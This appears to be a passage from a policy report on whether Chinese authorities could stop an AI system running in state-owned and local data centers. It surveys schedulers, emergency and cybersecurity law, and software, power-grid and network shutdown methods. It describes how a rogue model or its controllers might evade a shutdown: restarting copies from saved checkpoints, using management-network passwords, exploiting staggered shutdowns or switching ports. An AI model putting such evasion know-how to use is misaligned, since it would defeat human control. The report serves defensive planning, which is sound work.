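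The standard divides the work between two levels of software. A global scheduler assigns each job to a cluster or region, and a local scheduler assigns it to particular machines, runs it and reports its status. A national platform could in principle act as a global scheduler, but its order to stop would have no effect unless the local software accepted it.

| System | See the load | See whose job it is | Refuse new jobs | Stop a running job |
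|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengcheng test platform | Yes, at connected sites | Unclear | Probably, if they come through it | No evidence |
| MIIT's platform | Yes, through provincial platforms | Unclear | Probably, in its marketplace | No evidence |
| Xiamen's city platform | Yes | Yes, in daily reports | Not through the reporting interface | Not through the reporting interface |
| Sichuan pilot, deep access | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably, by canceling the machine |
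| Scheduler inside a data center | Yes | Yes, by account | Yes | Yes |

The Xiamen specification provides for monitoring centers but not for stopping them. Each center sends the city daily reports and information about contracts. The city's reply to a daily report contains a status code, a short message and a reference number, but no field for an instruction. Engineers could add one, but a center that makes contact once a day would be slow to receive an urgent order, so the city would need another channel that is always open.

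### Could a scheduler serve as an off switch?

A scheduler would be most effective at shutting down a program if a customer had submitted the program through it to a cloud that gave the scheduler deep access. The scheduler's operator might then be able to cancel the customer's jobs in several provinces without calling each site, much as China Telecom could on its own machines through Xirang.

Some city platforms send jobs to machines in other provinces. CAICT reports that Shenzhen's platform connects more than 130 pools of machines around the country, with over 17 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity. A startup from a Hong Kong university used it to train a model on machines in Guizhou. If officials in Guizhou wanted to stop such a job, the quickest way might be to contact the platform's operator in Shenzhen.

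Chains of platforms would make this harder. Hubei's platform accepts whole jobs and assigns them to machines based on cost, speed, security and other criteria. It also lets other companies' platforms use its machines and scheduling software. A job could therefore pass through two or three companies before it reached a machine, and each might know only the company before it. Officials would have to trace the job through each company to find the customer behind it or the machine running it.

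The scheduler would be far less useful against a program that a tenant's engineers start themselves on the tenant's own servers. Even if a large tenant like ByteDance reported its load to Pengcheng, the lab would have to ask the company or the site operator to act. Officials using the platform would not even see that a cluster in the unmonitored 1,000 EFLOPS was busy.

The national scheduling system is still at an early stage. More than 20 organizations that schedule computing joined the Pengcheng test platform in August 2026, according to 第一财经. They, or the sites they work with, presumably have the credentials to run and cancel jobs, so a stop order from the lab would have to go through them. MIIT plans to speed up the introduction of integrated scheduling on its own platform, which suggests that monitoring is much further developed than control.

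More money and political support may follow. A State Council meeting in September called for stronger monitoring and scheduling of computing resources, according to 新华网's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). The report presents this as a way to match supply with demand and use machines better, and doesn't mention emergency shutdowns.

Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, has compared the future of computing to electricity, which people can buy without caring where it comes from. Pengcheng lacks the control that lets a power company disconnect a customer. Other organizations own the sites it connects to, and they can keep their machines running if the data connection goes down.

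Officials could give the platforms a stop command by requiring data centers that join to grant deep access to their systems. The engineering looks manageable, since data center schedulers already have the necessary functions. But owners could reasonably object that a mistaken command could interrupt thousands of customers, and that an attacker who broke into the platform could shut down sites across the country. Some companies might keep their machines off the platform to avoid the risk, and officials would then see less than they do now.

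Even without a stop command, the platforms could help keep a canceled program from restarting. If a carrier canceled a customer's jobs, MIIT could send the account holder's name to the more than 200 providers in its marketplace, which could then refuse a new order. Xiamen uses official organization codes, which would make it harder for a company to return under a slightly different name, though a new shell company would have a new code.

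The monitoring data could also help confirm a shutdown, but only for an individual site or customer. At the Hohhot ratio, a cluster of 10,000 cards provides about 3.4 EFLOPS, or 0.25% of the computing power Pengcheng monitored in July. If the cluster stopped, the site's load would fall sharply, but the drop would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in the national total.

In Xiamen's system, at least, each center reports its own load figures. The interface encrypts and signs each report, so the city can tell that it came from the right center and that nobody changed it on the way. A center that wanted to hide a running job could still send false numbers with a valid signature. An inspector could catch this with an independent reading of the center's electricity use.

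## Who can order a state-owned site to stop

Several authorities in China could order a state-owned site to stop, and some of them have broad emergency powers. But none of the main laws mentions an order to shut down an AI system. Officials would have to treat an emergency involving one as a type the law already covers, such as an accident or a crime, and that choice would affect who takes charge and what they may order.

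### The carriers' three superiors

The carriers answer to three bodies in Beijing. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) represents the state as owner, the Communist Party chooses the top managers, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the industry.

SASAC reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. It sets performance targets for the carriers' parent groups and reviews how well their leaders meet them. This gives it influence over strategy and spending, but it doesn't run daily operations or have a leading role in emergencies. It appears only once in the national emergency plan that the party leadership and the State Council issued in February 2025, on a list of agencies that manage emergency supplies (full text in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025).

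The party influences the carriers through the people who run them. Its Central Organization Department selects the heads of the largest centrally owned companies, including all three carriers, and can move them between posts much as it moves provincial officials. In August 2015 the chairmen of China Telecom and China Unicom swapped companies, and a vice minister from MIIT took over China Mobile. The chairman normally also heads the company's party committee, so party leaders can send instructions to the top of a carrier without going through SASAC or the board.

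MIIT's authority comes from the Telecommunications Regulations, last revised in 2016. The regulations put the ministry in charge of the industry nationwide and give each province a telecom office under the ministry's leadership. A provincial office therefore takes its instructions from the ministry, even though the carrier branches it supervises also deal with the provincial government every day.

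Under the same regulations, the state must own at least 51 percent of any company that provides basic telecom services. This requirement doesn't apply to companies that offer only value-added services, which include data centers and cloud computing. The regulations also call for government and business to be kept separate. MIIT can license, inspect and fine a carrier, but the carrier's engineers work for its own managers.

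### A local center's owner

A local computing center answers first to the city or district government, which owns it through a local state company. The local party committee usually decides who runs that company, and SASAC in Beijing owns no part of it. The mayor could call the company's chairman directly, but a central ministry without a direct legal power over the site would normally have to go through the province and the city.

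The chain of command is less clear at a center with two sponsors, like Siming in Xiamen. The district could use its emergency powers to give China Mobile's branch an order, but it has no influence over the careers of the branch's managers. If the managers hesitated, they would probably call their own headquarters before acting.

### What the Emergency Response Law allows

The Emergency Response Law contains the broadest powers. NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024) explains that lawmakers put its revision on a special legislative plan in 2020 to fix gaps that Covid-19 had exposed. The revised law took effect in November 2024 and covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents.

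Under China's revised Emergency Response Law, the government in charge after an accident may ban or restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. It may also require help from people with special skills, who could include a tenant's engineers. After a public security incident, it may take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a defined area. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) compares the final wording with two earlier drafts, and all three versions include these powers.

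County governments can use these powers without owning the equipment. By law, the county is responsible for the first response, and higher levels can take over if it cannot cope. In principle, a county could give the same order to Huawei, a carrier or a local state company. Organizations at the scene must obey and must provide information needed for the response, unless another law provides otherwise. The confidentiality terms in a contract like Longgang's would therefore be a weak justification for withholding a tenant's name.

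State ownership adds to the penalties for disobeying an emergency order. Anyone who disobeys can face administrative penalties if serious harm results, but public officials who are directly responsible also face disciplinary action. Chinese law counts managers of state-owned companies as public officials. A carrier's branch manager who ignored an order would therefore risk his career through disciplinary action that does not apply to an engineer at ByteDance.

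The law also requires officials' measures to be proportionate to the danger, and if several would work, officials should choose the one that best protects other people's rights. That favors stopping a single program over cutting the power to a building that serves many unrelated customers. But if the tenant's engineers cannot be reached quickly, officials could reasonably argue that cutting the power is the only measure that would work in time.

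AI appears in the law only as a tool for responders, alongside cloud computing and big data. The word "equipment" is broad enough to include a server, so officials could probably use the law against a dangerous AI system, but they would have to make that interpretation themselves, under pressure.

### What the Cybersecurity Law allows

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. This was the first change to the law since its adoption in 2016, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amended law has a new article on AI, but the article creates no power to stop a model or a data center. It commits the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

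The older parts of the law are more useful for a shutdown. When a cyber incident occurs, the authorities must require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and keep the harm from spreading. Switching off a server could be one of those measures. National and provincial departments can also summon the head of a company and order it to fix a security problem, though such a meeting is better suited to a persistent risk than to an emergency.

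The law's strongest measure is a temporary restriction on network communications in a particular region. The State Council must order or approve it, and the reason must be national security, public order or a major public security incident. Such a restriction could cut a program off from its targets, but the machines would keep running.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates cybersecurity work under this law. MIIT, the police and other agencies supervise their own fields. Network operators must give the police and state security agencies technical help with criminal investigations and national security work. The police could therefore ask a tenant's engineers for help without going through the carrier.

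### Telecom rules that protect service

The Telecommunications Regulations mostly protect customers from interruptions. A carrier that cuts off network access without authorization can face a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or more if it profited. It also cannot suspend a user's service without a good reason. A company that wants to close a licensed telecom business must apply 90 days in advance.

Their one emergency power is also meant to keep services running. In a major natural disaster or similar emergency, MIIT may, with the State Council's approval, take over telecom facilities to make sure that important communications get through. An official could try to stretch this power to cover disconnecting a data center to free network capacity, but it is a weak basis for stopping the computers inside.

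MIIT or its provincial office can revoke the license of a company that commits a serious offense, such as attacking other people's networks, but it must first establish that the offense took place. Revocation would eventually put the company out of the telecom business, though it would not switch off any servers.

| Source of power | What officials may order | Who decides | Who must comply | Mention of AI |
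|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Limits on equipment, closure of premises, suspension of business; control of electricity in public security incidents | The government in charge, from the county up | Organizations and people at the scene | As a tool for responders |
| Cybersecurity Law, cyber incidents | Technical and other measures to contain the harm | The responsible authorities | Network operators | In a separate article on support and supervision |
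| Cybersecurity Law, regional restrictions | Limits on network communications | State Council | Networks in the region | None in this provision |
| Telecommunications Regulations | Use of telecom facilities for important communications | MIIT, with State Council approval | Owners of telecom facilities | None |
| National emergency plan | A command structure and a higher level of response | Party and government leaders at each level | Officials and emergency services | In a list of risks to monitor |

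### Who takes command

Under the national emergency plan, provincial party and government leaders normally command the response to the two most serious grades of incident, while cities and counties handle the rest. The central leadership can set up a national headquarters if necessary. The plan also says officials should raise the response level decisively for unlikely but extreme events. That instruction would suit an AI emergency well, because officials would have no earlier case by which to judge how serious it was.

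The plan lists AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, along with epidemics, extreme weather and unusual movements in finance. It does not define an AI emergency or specify who would handle one. It leaves the exact conditions for a national response to more specialized plans. The Cybersecurity Law requires such plans for cyber incidents. They must grade incidents by harm and reach and set out a response for each grade. If the cyber plan had no grade that fit an AI system out of human control, officials would have to decide on one before they knew who was in command.

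Officials might also disagree about the type of emergency. Under the national plan, cyber incidents count as accidents, which CAC coordinates, while crime and terrorism count as public security incidents, which the Ministry of Public Security coordinates. An AI system's attack on hospitals could be either, and it might be unclear for the first few hours whether a person was directing it. The plan recognizes that types of emergency can overlap, and officials are to analyze each case.

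The label affects which powers officials can use. The Emergency Response Law explicitly lets them control the electricity supply only in public security incidents. Under the accident rules, they could still ban the use of the servers, which should have the same effect as cutting the electricity if the site operator cooperates. The police also have investigative powers that other agencies lack. Only the police, state security agencies and prosecutors may inspect the content of telecom traffic, so a carrier that suspected a tenant could not lawfully read the tenant's messages to check.

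It is also harder to tell who must act if the attacking program is running in China Mobile's building B02 in Wuhu and the hospitals are in another province. Organizations where the incident occurs must obey emergency orders, which could mean the hospitals, the data center or both. When an emergency affects several areas, the government above all of them takes charge, or the governments above each of them share responsibility. For two provinces, the only common superior is the central government. The law allows local officials to report past the next level up when necessary, so the news could reach Beijing quickly, but the decision might take longer.

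Longgang's servers raise a similar problem because they are in Guizhou, where officials have territorial authority over an emergency. Longgang could avoid the question of authority by asking its own company to shut the servers down, because an owner doesn't need emergency powers to switch off its own equipment.

### Drills

The law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, which includes important telecom systems, to have plans for cyber incidents and practice them regularly. CAC must organize regular drills for these operators, and the departments that oversee each industry must hold their own. The national emergency plan also requires whoever leads an emergency plan to test it regularly.

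Some provinces have added their own rules. Gansu province, where the Qingyang cluster is located, issued rules in July 2025 on how to write, rehearse and revise emergency plans. It sent them to central government units in Gansu as well as to its own cities and departments. A province can use rules like these to bring centrally owned operators into its planning.

None of these provisions requires anyone to practice shutting down an AI system. Critical infrastructure must be able to run stably and continuously, so operators have more reason to practice keeping services running. In DigiChina's forum on China's latest five-year plan, the security analyst Mei Danowski notes that the plan is the first to include disaster recovery and backup systems. An operator who has learned in drills to restore a failed service within minutes could, out of habit, restart a program that officials had just stopped.

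A useful shutdown drill would test the whole chain, from the official who gives the order to the engineer who carries it out. The official would issue a practice order late at night, naming a tenant but not a building. Observers would time how long the order took to reach an engineer who could end a harmless test program, then check whether the program started again elsewhere. The drill would cost little and would answer several questions that cannot be resolved from the legal texts.

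### The case that ownership gives control

The argument from ownership is that the state appoints the managers, the managers obey, and their staff can switch off the machines. If all of this is true, the authorities can tell a carrier to shut down a site without needing a special law, just as an owner can close a factory.

The party chooses the carriers' leaders, and local leaders have similar influence over local state companies. In an emergency, managers would likely obey an order to stop, because refusing would put their careers at risk. A state-owned company can also accept a loss because its owner has asked it to, while a private company would have more reason to ask who would cover it.

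China's political system can also move quickly once its leaders agree. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina forum that when China's leaders consider an industry strategic, they can align laws, permits and local trials faster than democracies can. Her example is driverless taxis, which operated in more than 20 Chinese cities when commercial services were permitted in only six American cities.

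That example, though, shows coordination over months and years to get something started. Zhang also describes what the five-year plan calls "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a new technology develop and step in quickly when specific risks appear. But they often wait until the problems are widespread and politically hard to ignore. Officials could therefore be slow to act on an engineer's early warning, even if they would respond quickly to a visible disaster.

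The claim that operators can act is the weakest part of the argument. It holds for China Mobile's own cluster in Hohhot, but only partly for rented halls, where the carrier's control is purely physical. Longgang's company can give its contractor an order, but it cannot appoint or dismiss the contractor's managers.

### The case that government is too fragmented

Critics of the simple ownership argument point out that the Chinese state is made up of many organizations with different aims. Political scientists have studied this since the 1980s, when Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described how ministries and provinces bargained over energy projects. Many state bodies have equal rank and cannot give each other binding orders. A ministry and a province have the same rank, for example, so a dispute between them may have to go to the State Council.

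In the recent data center boom, many local officials wanted growth and investment, so they kept building even as Beijing tried to avoid scattered construction. Beijing chose the hubs partly for that reason, but Shaanxi, which is not a hub province, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist. MERICS found central agencies, local governments and companies starting similar computing projects, and quoted the head of the National Data Administration urging local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction.

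Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads the new five-year plan's call for "orderly construction" as Beijing's attempt to reassert central authority over where computing capacity goes. Her reading suggests that Beijing had trouble using that authority before.

This evidence is convincing about investment but less relevant to emergencies. A mayor who built an unnecessary data center could expect new jobs and a better growth figure, and others might have to repay the debts. But a mayor would gain almost nothing by keeping a dangerous program running after Beijing ordered it stopped, and could lose his position the same week. In an emergency, fragmentation is more likely to cause confusion and delay than open resistance.

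A long halt would be different. If Beijing told every local center to stop training large models for a year, the owners would still have loans to repay and local officials would still want growth, so some would probably look for exceptions or describe their work as something else. Their incentives would resemble those of the construction boom. The nearest precedents are Beijing's earlier orders on cryptocurrency mining and foreign chips.

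The two views fit different kinds of state-owned sites. Ownership is a good predictor of control over a carrier's own machines because one company can receive the order and carry it out. Fragmentation matters more at carrier sites with private tenants, where several agencies have some authority over different companies in the same building. It matters most for local computing centers as a group. Each may obey its own government, but a central authority would need hundreds of local governments to pass on the same order and check that the centers complied.

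### Where an order would stall

A delay is most likely at the start, before anyone has issued a formal order. CAC, the police and MIIT could each have a good claim to lead, and the province would normally command the response on the ground. The national plan allows for some friction by having a national headquarters, among other jobs, manage relations between centrally owned organizations and the local government where an emergency happens. Such a headquarters may take hours to set up. Beijing could save that time by naming one lead agency for AI emergencies in advance.

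A tenant cannot use its lease to overrule a lawful emergency order, and a maintenance contract can exempt such suspensions from penalties, as Longgang's does. Contracts are a bigger obstacle to an informal request. If an official from SASAC called a carrier and asked it to cut off a tenant, the carrier would have to decide whether the call justified suspending service, and the tenant could later argue that it didn't.

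The legal route gives the carrier better protection, because the government that sets up an emergency headquarters is legally liable for the orders that headquarters issues. A call from the party or the owner may come sooner but does not clearly give the same protection. The quickest safe approach would be for SASAC or the party to tell the carrier's leaders to get their engineers ready while the government in charge prepared the formal order.

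Compensation is less certain. The law provides for fair compensation when property the government requisitions is damaged or lost. A ban on using servers is not obviously a requisition, since the government wouldn't be using them either. After an emergency, local governments must draw up plans for relief and compensation that take account of the measures they took, but the law has no formula for a cloud company's lost sales. A large tenant with millions of users might comply at once and sue later, or it might spend the first hour consulting its lawyers before deciding whether to comply.

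Fear of acting without written approval could cause delays at every level. The Emergency Response Law allows officials to be punished for responding too late or badly, if harm results. But the final text, unlike the earlier drafts, requires their superiors to consider the causes, the response and the official's degree of fault. Companies face fines of 2 to 10 million yuan, the largest in the Cybersecurity Law's rules on protecting networks, for security failures that cause critical infrastructure to lose its main functions. Obeying a shutdown order is not a security failure, but a manager who takes an important system offline will want proof of the order.

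People on site have some protection if they act without waiting for an order. Under the national plan, an organization involved in an emergency is supposed to control the situation immediately. The final version of the law also refers to the defense of necessity, which covers people who act to avert an ongoing danger. A technician who cut the power during an attack could rely on this defense, but he would have to show afterward that the danger was real and his response reasonable. That may be difficult, because he may know only that a server is busy when he has to decide.

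Most of this hesitation is avoidable. A government that activates an emergency response has to state the response level, the measures it is taking and how long it expects them to last. Officials could prepare a short form for these details and the names of the tenant and site, with a phone number the duty engineer can call to verify the order. Carriers and local owners could then authorize their staff in advance to act on a verified form without waiting for headquarters.

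## Stopping the machines through software, power and the network

Once a valid order reaches someone who can act on it, there are five ways to stop a machine. The narrowest ends a single program, while the broadest disconnect a whole site from the power grid or the internet. A data center can keep computing after losing either connection.

| Means | Who can do it | What else stops | How someone can undo it |
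|---|---|---|---|
| End the job in software | The tenant's or cloud's administrators | Usually nothing | Start the program again, here or elsewhere |
| Switch servers off remotely | Whoever controls the hardware management network | Other programs on those servers | Switch them on the same way |
| Cut power inside the building | The site operator's staff | Everything in that rack, row or hall | Close the breakers |
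| Cut the grid supply | The grid company | Anything on the same line without backup power | Start the generators or reconnect the line |
| Cut the fiber or block traffic | The carriers that connect the site | Online services of everyone on that link | Restore the link or use another route |

### Ending a job and switching off servers

An administrator can cancel a job in the scheduler or stop the program directly on each machine. Training programs save their progress at intervals, so a customer with a few minutes' warning can save again and lose almost nothing. If a run on 10,000 cards is stopped without warning an hour after its last save, 10,000 card-hours of work are lost. Anyone who has the saved files can resume the run elsewhere, so the administrator has to secure those files as well as block the customer's account.

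Barnett and colleagues give software tools for restricting AI work their lowest grade for readiness and warn that these tools may be easier to subvert than other methods. They see no technological hurdle to controls at the data center, such as kill switches for chips and limits on the connections between them. The low grade for software makes sense when a customer is trying to evade a limit, but it matters less when the administrators cooperate, since they cancel jobs every day.

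Most data center servers can also be switched off remotely. Each contains a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, with its own network connection. The controller works as long as the server has electricity, even if the main processors have frozen, and a short script can use these controllers to switch off thousands of servers within minutes. Because the controllers don't depend on the operating system, this method can work against a program that has taken over the operating system. It fails if the program also has the passwords for the management network, so careful operators keep that network separate.

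A carrier controls these small computers in its own chip cluster. In a rented hall the tenant normally controls them, and in Gui'an Longgang's contractor would. Shutting down a cloud server that several customers share stops all of their programs at once. A large training run usually stops before the last server does, because its chips constantly exchange results and can't continue without some of them. Canceling the job first keeps the scheduler from restarting it on spare servers.

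A server switched off remotely can be switched back on the same way. Many servers also have a setting that starts them automatically when power returns. If staff cut power to a hall and later restored it for another customer, they could accidentally restart the target servers.

### Cutting power inside the building

The site operator's staff usually have to open two breakers to cut power to a rack, because most racks have a second feed in case the first fails. The breakers have to be between the batteries and the servers. If staff open the building's main switch instead, the batteries and generators take over as they would in a blackout.

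Staff also adjust the power system for ordinary reasons. At a China Telecom data center in central China, they switch on power modules only as the load requires, according to the official list of energy-efficient data centers. This saves electricity and suggests that the staff know which equipment feeds which machines.

Anything else in the hall stops as well, including storage and network equipment that machines in other halls may need. GSMA's *China Telecom*, a case study by the mobile industry's trade body, notes that the carrier's data centers also house core functions of its mobile network. A technician who opened the wrong breakers at a carrier's site could interrupt phone service, so staff need a building plan that marks the rooms where the power must stay on.

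A breaker takes seconds to close again. To keep the machines off, staff can lock it open and give the key to an inspector. The inspector can then check the meter on each feed, which should show almost no load.

### Cutting the grid supply

A grid company can disconnect a site without help from anyone inside it. NDRC's *电力负荷管理办法（2023 年版）* (2023), the national rules on managing electricity demand, have been in force since October 2023. They require grid companies to build remote control systems that will gradually cover all customers supplied at high voltage, probably including any large data center.

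The systems are for power shortages, when the provincial authorities can start a rationing plan that requires each listed customer to cut its use by a set amount. If a customer uses more than its share, the grid company can reduce its load remotely and, in serious cases, stop supplying it. Customers normally get at least a day's notice, but this isn't required in emergencies.

In Shanghai the warning can be much shorter. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2021 年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案》的通知* (2021), the city's power company could cut off about 25,000 customers in four rounds, between 30 and 45 minutes after telling them. These are planned times, and the real ones could be longer. Together the rounds would cut demand by up to 3.5 gigawatts, about twelve times the power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's four densely cooled buildings in Horinger.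 The city could presumably cut off a single data center in the same way.

The data center would probably keep running on batteries and then on diesel generators, as Alibaba's site in Ulanqab would. Caterpillar's *Data Center upgrades energy solution* describes a Shanghai data center with four blocks, each with two grid connections and five diesel generators. Together, a block's five generators provide 10 megawatts, about what its transformers carry at half load. The Agricultural Bank of China's new data center in Horinger has 74 diesel generators, according to their manufacturer, Cummins (2025). A site like this can run until its fuel tanks are empty, and trucks can refill them.

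Cutting grid power would shut a site down only if officials also got the operator to leave the backup generators off, or stopped fuel deliveries and waited for the generators to run out. An operator who agreed to leave the generators off would presumably also agree to switch off the breakers that feed the servers, which is quicker and affects fewer machines. A grid cut therefore helps most when the staff refuse to act or nobody can reach them. It can also help keep a site off after inspectors have disabled the generators.

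The rationing rules make a shutdown harder in one respect. During a shortage, owners of emergency generators must run them whenever grid dispatchers tell them to. The rules also require rationing drills before every summer and winter peak, so staff at a data center on the list may have practiced keeping the machines on when the grid supply falls. An order to stop AI servers would therefore have to mention the generators explicitly.

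The rules protect telecom services, hospitals, banks and the main party and government offices from rationing, but they don't mention data centers. A carrier could argue that its data centers are part of its telecom network. A private operator would have a weaker case, though it could point to any banks or hospitals among its customers. So state ownership might make a site harder to cut off through this system. Officials could override these priorities with an emergency order, which has a different legal basis, and still use the grid company's equipment.

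Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the power grid as a possible last resort if an AI system has spread to personal computers, along with cyber weapons and electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a wide area. They call for more research on these measures and are unsure that any of them would work. A regional blackout would turn off home desktop computers, but the best-equipped data centers would keep running on backup power, and the blackout would do great harm to everyone in the region.

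### The power rationing of 2021

China had a severe electricity shortage in September 2021, caused mainly by a lack of coal and high coal prices. More than half of the country's provincial-level regions rationed power. Most of them planned the cuts and warned industrial customers in advance, according to the South China Morning Post.

The three northeastern provinces, with around 100 million people, also had sudden blackouts. Carbon Brief (2021) describes households losing electricity for days without notice. In Liaoning province, a blackout stopped the ventilation at a foundry, and 23 workers went to the hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Caixin's *Power Outages Are Putting Lives at Risk in China's Energy-Rich Northeast* (2021). Traffic lights went out during rush hour in Shenyang. Reuters' *China energy crunch triggers alarm, pleas for more coal* (2021) reported that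 the blackouts also shut down elevators and 3G mobile coverage.

A source at State Grid, one of the two main grid companies, told Caixin that cutting off homes was a last resort to keep the whole system from collapsing. State Grid had warned that it would ration the heaviest industrial users, but the source said this had not been fully carried out. If so, it cut off homes partly because the targeted cuts to industry had fallen short. Remote control of individual customers, as in the 2023 rules, should make this less likely because it depends less on their cooperation.

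Data centers were not exempt everywhere. Shanghai's plan for that winter listed large customers in information services for cuts of up to 73 megawatts, with 24 hours' notice. This category may include the offices of software companies as well as data centers. The power company would turn to these customers only after making 5.1 gigawatts of cuts elsewhere.

The private data center company GDS lost some of its grid supply in the third quarter of 2021. Its chief financial officer told investors on an earnings call that the company spent 19 million yuan on backup power that quarter, at about three times the unit cost of grid power (GDS Holdings, 2021). He said grid power typically cost 0.65 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the biggest cities. At three times that price, 19 million yuan would buy almost 10 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 1 percent of the electricity GDS used in the quarter. According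 to the company's results, filed on HKEXnews, grid power was limited only "in certain areas".

Two competitors reported even smaller effects. Chindata Group's *CD Q3 2021 Earnings Call* described the effect on operations as "next to zero" and partly credited the company's choice of regions with plenty of energy. An executive in VNET Group's *VNET Q3 2021 Earnings Call* mentioned only "some power control measures". All three companies wanted to reassure investors, but they would have struggled to hide a long outage from their customers. The shortage seems to have raised GDS's costs without stopping its customers' machines.

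Shanghai still uses this kind of rationing plan. The commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2024 年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案》的通知* (2025) gives priority to companies in "strategic emerging industries", among others. AI companies could well qualify, which would make ordinary rationing even less likely to affect them than in 2021.

### Cutting the fiber

A carrier can disconnect a data center from the internet remotely by disabling the connection on its own network equipment, and can restore it just as easily. If a crew cuts the cable instead, another crew has to splice it, which can take hours. An important site will have at least two routes, as MIIT's 2023 plan recommends. If the routes belong to different carriers, each carrier has to act. All the customers who share the connection lose their online services, whether or not they use AI.

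Once started, a training run inside one site can continue without outside network connections until it finishes or something breaks. The chips exchange data over cables in the building, and the training data and saved progress are normally stored nearby. If the outside connections were cut, engineers in another city could no longer monitor the run. A run spread over several sites, like those the carriers have tested, would stall because its parts could no longer exchange results.

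A model cannot answer users' questions or attack other computers without a network connection. It stays loaded on the chips, however, and can start again as soon as the connection returns.

Cutting the connection too early can make the rest of the shutdown harder, because an administrator in another city can't cancel a job at an offline site, and platforms such as Pengcheng's stop receiving data from it. If a program is attacking hospitals or copying itself to other sites, it makes sense to cut the connection first and send someone to the building afterward. For an ordinary training run, the administrators should cancel the job before cutting the connection.

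### Xinjiang in 2009 and the disruption of August 2025

The Chinese authorities kept the whole region of Xinjiang mostly offline for months after ethnic riots began in its capital, Urumqi, on July 5, 2009. Nearly 200 people died in the riots. Internet providers there stopped service from midnight on July 6, according to an internet user's account summarized in Global Voices' *When the network was cut in Xinjiang* (2010). Text messages and international calls stopped too. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Internet Available in Xinjiang, But Controls Over Information Remain* (2010) quotes the city's Communist Party secretary as saying on July 7 that the authorities had cut the internet to "quench the riot quickly".

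The cut affected about 20 million people. Some took a 13-hour train ride to Liuyuan, outside the region, to use an internet cafe, according to OpenNet Initiative's *What Internet?* (2010). By late January 2010, a few official news sites were available again, but most of the internet was not, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Internet still not restored in Xinjiang* (2010). Full service returned on May 14, ten months after the cut, according to McDonald's *China says Internet fully restored in Xinjiang* (2010).

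The Xinjiang shutdown is good evidence that providers will obey an order to disconnect customers, and that the authorities can enforce it for a long time. Service stopped within about a day of the riots' start. But the cut was very imprecise, punishing millions of people for the actions of a few. It also left the region's computers on. Residents could still open websites hosted inside Xinjiang, so at least some servers there were running. A training run in Xinjiang could have continued too. And just as residents took the train out of the region to get online, someone could carry a model out of a disconnected region on a disk.

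A much shorter disruption took place on August 20, 2025, between about 00:34 and 01:48 Beijing time. Wu (2025), in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*, traced it to the Great Firewall, the system that filters internet traffic between China and other countries. The firewall sent computers forged instructions to drop their connections, targeting all cross-border traffic on port 443, the port number normally used for encrypted websites.

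Other common ports kept working, including 22, which engineers use to log in to servers remotely, and 8443, an alternative port for encrypted websites. A program that needed to reach a server abroad could have switched to one of these ports. Traffic within China should have been unaffected, so a model in Horinger could have kept serving users in Beijing.

Wu could not establish the cause. The forged messages did not exactly match those of any known part of the firewall, so they came from either a new device or a known one that was misconfigured or working in a new way. If the blocking was a mistake, it shows what the equipment can do but not how quickly officials can use it on purpose. In either case, the equipment selected traffic by type, not by site or customer. To stop one model, officials would need to block particular addresses, and the model's owner could then move the service to new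 ones.

### An illustrative shutdown at three sites

Suppose officials issue a valid order to stop an AI model running at three sites, and everyone who receives the order is willing to obey. One copy runs in a carrier's own chip cluster, another in a hall that an internet company rents at a carrier's park, and a third on servers that a customer rents in a city computing center run by a contractor.

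| Site | Who must act | Quickest means | Public services that might lose computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's own chip cluster | The carrier's cluster administrators, with site staff on standby | Cancel the job and block the account | None if only this job stops; phone service if staff cut power to the wrong room |
| Tenant's hall at a carrier park | The internet company's engineers, or the carrier's shift staff if nobody can reach them | End the program, or else open the hall's breakers | Hospitals and government offices that use the internet company's cloud |
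| City center run by a contractor | The owner, to give permission, and the contractor's shift engineers | Switch off the customer's servers over the management network | Few if only those servers stop; hospitals, universities and city offices if the whole center does |

The hall rented by the internet company is the hardest case, because if the company's engineers don't answer the phone, the carrier's staff may have to cut power to the whole hall. A hospital that keeps patient records in the company's cloud could then lose access to them, even though the records have nothing to do with the model. Cloud companies often keep copies at a second site, but switching to them can take time, and smaller customers may not have paid for a second copy.

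Medical customers use carrier sites. Vertiv, which supplied power equipment for China Telecom's cloud center in Qingdao, lists government, finance and medical organizations among the main customers of the center's disaster recovery service. A hospital might not notice at first if Qingdao went offline, but it would have lost its backup just when officials were shutting down other sites. The carrier could reduce this risk by keeping a list of the racks that serve hospitals and emergency services, with a number to call before cutting the power.

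Officials also have to decide whether to stop all three copies at the same time or each one as soon as they can. Suppose they send the order at 2:00 a.m. The carrier's administrators are ready at 2:10, the contractor has the owner's permission at 2:30, and the internet company's engineers log in at 2:40. If officials wait until everyone is ready, the model runs for 40 more minutes. If they don't wait, whoever controls the model sees the first copy disappear at 2:10 and has half an hour to start new ones elsewhere. Waiting would be reasonable for a training run. During an attack on hospitals, it would be better to stop each copy as soon as possible and have the carriers block the remaining copies' traffic in the meantime.

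Keeping the model off takes different work at each site. The carrier's administrators can secure the model's saved files and leave the rest of the cluster running. The contractor can leave the customer's servers off, but it also has to block the customer's access to any storage where copies of the model remain. If the carrier's staff have cut power to the rented hall, the internet company will soon want the power back for its other services. Before anyone restores it, technicians should unplug the servers that held the model so that they don't start up with the rest.

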